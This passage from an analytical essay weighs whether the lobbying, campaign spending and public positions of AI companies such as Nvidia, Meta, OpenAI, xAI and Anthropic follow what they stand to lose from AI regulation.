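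If two companies with the same exposure took opposite positions, that would be evidence against the idea that companies' positions follow what they stand to lose. So would an expensive campaign against a rule that would cost the company almost nothing. The strongest evidence would be a company that kept supporting an expensive rule when it was about to pass, because a company loses nothing by supporting a bill that has no chance of passing.

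Researchers also need to estimate what a company stands to lose from a rule before they look at its position on that rule. Otherwise they can nearly always think of a hidden advantage to explain the company's support, and no evidence could count against the claim that it acts out of self-interest.

### What the companies spend

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The second quarter, covered by Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), is the latest with separate figures for every company. The table adds those figures to first-quarter figures from the campaign group Tech Oversight.

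| Company | Main rule at stake | Disclosed or estimated exposure | Public position | Known spending (lobbying is for January to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Export controls | $65 billion to $130 billion of market value in April 2025 | Opposes limits on chip sales | $2.6 million on lobbying |
| Meta | EU AI Act, state bills | EU fine of up to about $6 billion | Refused to sign the EU code, opposes differing state laws | $13 million on lobbying, $65 million planned for the midterms |
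| Alphabet | EU AI Act | EU fine of up to about $12 billion | Signed the code with reservations, wants federal law to override state laws | $9.4 million on lobbying |
| Microsoft | EU AI Act | EU fine of up to about $10 billion | Signed the code | $5.6 million on lobbying |
| OpenAI | A power to delay or block models | About half of a new model's value in the one-year example | Wants national rules, objected to a Massachusetts bill | $2.2 million on lobbying, $25 million from its president |
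| xAI | California's training-data law | No figure; trade secrets and copyright claims | Sued to stop the law | $0.4 million on lobbying, by X alone |
| Anthropic | A power to delay or block models | $150 million to $20 billion, if the yearly chance of a suspension is 5% | Supports such a power, with limits | $3.6 million on lobbying, $40 million to an advocacy group |

The exposure column combines a measured loss, legal maximums and worked examples, so it can't rank the companies precisely. The lobbying totals include unrelated work. For example, Issue One reports that Meta tried to add legal immunity to a bill on children's online safety. The federal totals also leave out lobbying in the states, where Bloomberg Law's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026) described a "lobbying blitz".

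OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO's growth rates imply that the three spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups must count differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

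Much more money has gone into elections and advocacy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors before the midterms, and attributes it to their financial stake in the rules. But the money came from both sides of the debate over those rules. If the total covers both of Anthropic's gifts, more than a fifth of it went to a group that wants stronger safeguards.

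Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates. The two main networks are Leading the Future and Public First. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each.

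Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. That is almost three times the Act's maximum penalty for a repeat violation, and the Act had already passed. The campaign makes more sense as a warning to legislators who might write a more expensive law than as a way to avoid the costs of this one. Public First spent about $15 million backing Bores, who finished second to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

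### Nvidia and export controls

Nvidia's position is the easiest to explain by what it stands to lose. Chief executive Jensen Huang called American chip controls "a failure" in May 2025, weeks after the licence requirement for the company's H20 chip had led to a $4.5 billion charge. Later that year Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

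Nvidia's lobbying budget fits less well with what it stands to lose. If a new restriction would cost as much as the one in April 2025, lowering its chance by one percentage point would be worth $650 million to $1.3 billion. Nvidia spent $2.6 million on lobbying in six months, less than Anthropic. One likely reason is that Huang can make his case to the president in person. Issue One counts him among the executives with direct influence over the administration's AI policy, and lobbying reports don't include the value of that access.

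### Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft on the EU code

Several companies had to decide at the same time whether to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, although Alphabet warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

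Differences in their customers may explain why Alphabet and Microsoft signed the code and Meta didn't. Alphabet and Microsoft sell AI services to European businesses, which may want a supplier that has signed. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so signing would bring it fewer sales. The fines don't explain the difference, since Alphabet's maximum fine is about twice Meta's, and Meta has to comply with the Act whether or not it signs. The customer explanation is plausible, but it would be easy to invent after seeing who had signed.

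Meta has put more money into fighting state bills. In 2025 it announced a super PAC to support friendly state lawmakers, and its policy executive Brian Rice cited a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", according to Quartz. Common Dreams, drawing on the New York Times, put Meta's planned spending on the 2026 midterms at $65 million, with one group for Republicans and one for Democrats.

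The penalties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws are far too small to justify that sum. Laws on children and chatbots could cost Meta more. Issue One notes that juries in California and New Mexico found the company negligent in cases over harm to children and ordered it to pay millions in damages.

### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's position has changed as its value has grown. In May 2023, when the company was worth about $29 billion, chief executive Sam Altman asked senators to create an agency to license the most capable models. Microsoft made a similar proposal that month. By May 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about ten times as much, and Altman told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

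A company would shift this way if its positions followed what it stood to lose, but other changes could also have caused the shift. The White House had become hostile to regulation, and Chinese models had become stronger competitors. Licensing also had little chance of becoming law in 2023, so OpenAI risked almost nothing by supporting it.

OpenAI has since accepted some limits. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to slow down, and temporarily stopped training its strongest models. A company loses much less by slowing down with its competitors than by stopping alone. A joint slowdown might also have weakened the case for a binding law, so the pledge is only moderate evidence that OpenAI is concerned about the technology.

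OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among Leading the Future's largest donors, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told staff he had no plans to give it another $25 million. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This retreat is compatible with an unchanged motive, because a company or donor should stop spending when the money no longer changes a rule's chances of passing.

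xAI has fought rules on training data harder than rules on safety. Elon Musk backed SB 1047 in 2024, although it would have applied to xAI. In 2025 xAI signed only the EU code's chapter on safety and security, leaving out the chapters on transparency and copyright. That December it sued to stop AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

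AB 2013 sets no fines of its own, so the risk to companies is what rivals and copyright owners could learn from the training data summaries it requires. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic face much the same risk as xAI, but of the four, only xAI sued. The other three may have left the expense of a lawsuit to xAI, since a victory would help them all.

### Other reasons to oppose a rule

Some opponents of regulation object on principle. In the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen argues that people would die if AI development slowed. He also invests in many AI companies, so he has both a principled and a financial reason to oppose regulation. To separate the two motives, one would need to find investors who share his belief but own no AI shares, or who own AI shares but want strict rules.

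Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes Leading the Future's stated mission, which includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Many people without a stake in AI share that worry, but Nvidia and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions from it about export controls. Nvidia argues that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a protected market, while Anthropic wants strict controls because chips help Chinese developers catch up. Each company's argument suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

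It is easier to test whether a company objects only to differences between state laws, because such a company should accept a strict federal law or strict state laws that match. OpenAI's actions in Massachusetts are partly consistent with that position. It objected to the AI language in a state bill and asked legislators to consider a requirement similar to one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Illinois requires outside audits, so OpenAI was not asking for the weakest available law. Leading the Future's position is less consistent, because it wants a single set of rules that is also light.

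Companies may also believe that the danger is small. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argued for years that fears of AI escaping human control were exaggerated. If he is right, a strict rule has costs and few benefits, and a company could reasonably oppose it whatever the effect on its share price. Companies may prefer to listen to experts whose views are convenient, but LeCun held his views before Meta had much AI revenue to protect.

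### What the statistics add

Meng and Rode related each company's stake in the Waxman–Markey climate bill to its lobbying. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI rules. The IMF's *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* finds that lobbying did not explain the higher returns of companies established in Europe, which suggests that investors were not merely rewarding political influence. But the paper doesn't test whether companies with more to lose lobbied more.

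A rough comparison of the companies in the table shows no clear link between exposure and lobbying spending. At the rate of early 2026, Meta spends about $130 a year on federal lobbying per million dollars of revenue, Anthropic $110, Microsoft $34 and Nvidia $24. Anthropic's high figure is expected, since the company depends entirely on AI models. But Nvidia has the largest measured loss and spends the least relative to revenue, and Meta's total includes lobbying on many other disputes. With so few companies, even a close match between exposure and spending could be a coincidence.

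### Why does Anthropic support rules that could cost it money?

In July 2024 Anthropic opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 as first drafted, partly because it would have let the state act against a developer before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 the company endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker.

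In June 2026 Anthropic went further and proposed letting governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with penalties tied to worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company also asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one.

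The bill that Anthropic was circulating in October was narrower. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). SB 53 uses the same numbers to define catastrophic risk, so the bigger changes are the word "imminent" and the procedure. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or to outside evaluators and would have to consider the harm to the developer, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

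**Sincere belief.** Anthropic says it wants these rules because AI is dangerous. When it announced its first gift to Public First Action, it denied that the policies were for its own benefit and said they meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". Its founders were worried about AI before they had a company to protect. Transformer reports that Anthropic employees have given $5.29 million of their own money to political groups involved in AI, including $1 million from Amodei. Many of these employees presumably own shares that strict rules could make less valuable.

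The corporate gifts are weaker evidence. Anthropic (2026) has given Public First Action $40 million and barred the group from using the money to influence elections, though a restricted gift can free other money for campaigns. The gift is 0.002% of Anthropic's market value of about $2.0 trillion, so even a tiny commercial advantage would repay it.

Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests prevailed in the October draft. The draft would override state frontier laws, let evaluators certify themselves, and give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, says Anthropic fears a government that enforces rules against Anthropic more than one that can't enforce them against everybody.

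The timing supports Mowshowitz. The Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, and the company's next proposal would have a court check the department's power over developers. Yet someone who sincerely feared AI could also want that check, especially after a judge had found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Hashim says the proposal also has good provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. A company spokesperson defended its contents as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

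**Advantage over rivals.** In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy". The charge is weak if the strategy is supposed to hurt start-ups, because the June framework covers only developers that train very large models and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research (Anthropic, 2026).

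The idea that Anthropic supports rules that burden its competitors fits better for large rivals. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models when it endorsed SB 53, so the law cost it little and might have cost others more. Anthropic welcomed the fact that all covered models would be "legally held to this standard". If penalties were tied to revenue, Alphabet would also pay about six times as much as Anthropic for the same violation. But a company that feared a race to cut safety spending would also want its rivals bound by the same rules.

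Lansing argues that supporting regulation is good publicity because it makes Anthropic look trustworthy to a suspicious public. This could explain a public endorsement such as the one for SB 53, but it doesn't easily explain the October draft, which Anthropic showed to legislators in private and which damaged its reputation among safety advocates when it leaked.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 doesn't show which of these four readings is right, because all of them predict that it would support a law that cost little to comply with and matched its existing practice. The Massachusetts bill is somewhat more informative because Anthropic backed it and OpenAI objected, even though both companies depend on selling frontier models. Different beliefs or different compliance costs could explain the disagreement.

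The next version of Anthropic's bill should be more useful evidence on this question. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, has said the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Hashim's reading will look stronger if the company clarifies only that language. If it also accepts licensed evaluators and lets the Commerce Department raise standards over time, it will be giving up protections worth money to it.

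The Senate negotiations could be an even better test, because a bill backed by leaders of both parties might pass. Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If Anthropic was holding out for stricter rules at the risk of getting none, that would be hard to explain by profit, but if it wanted milder rules, it was acting much as the motive account predicts.
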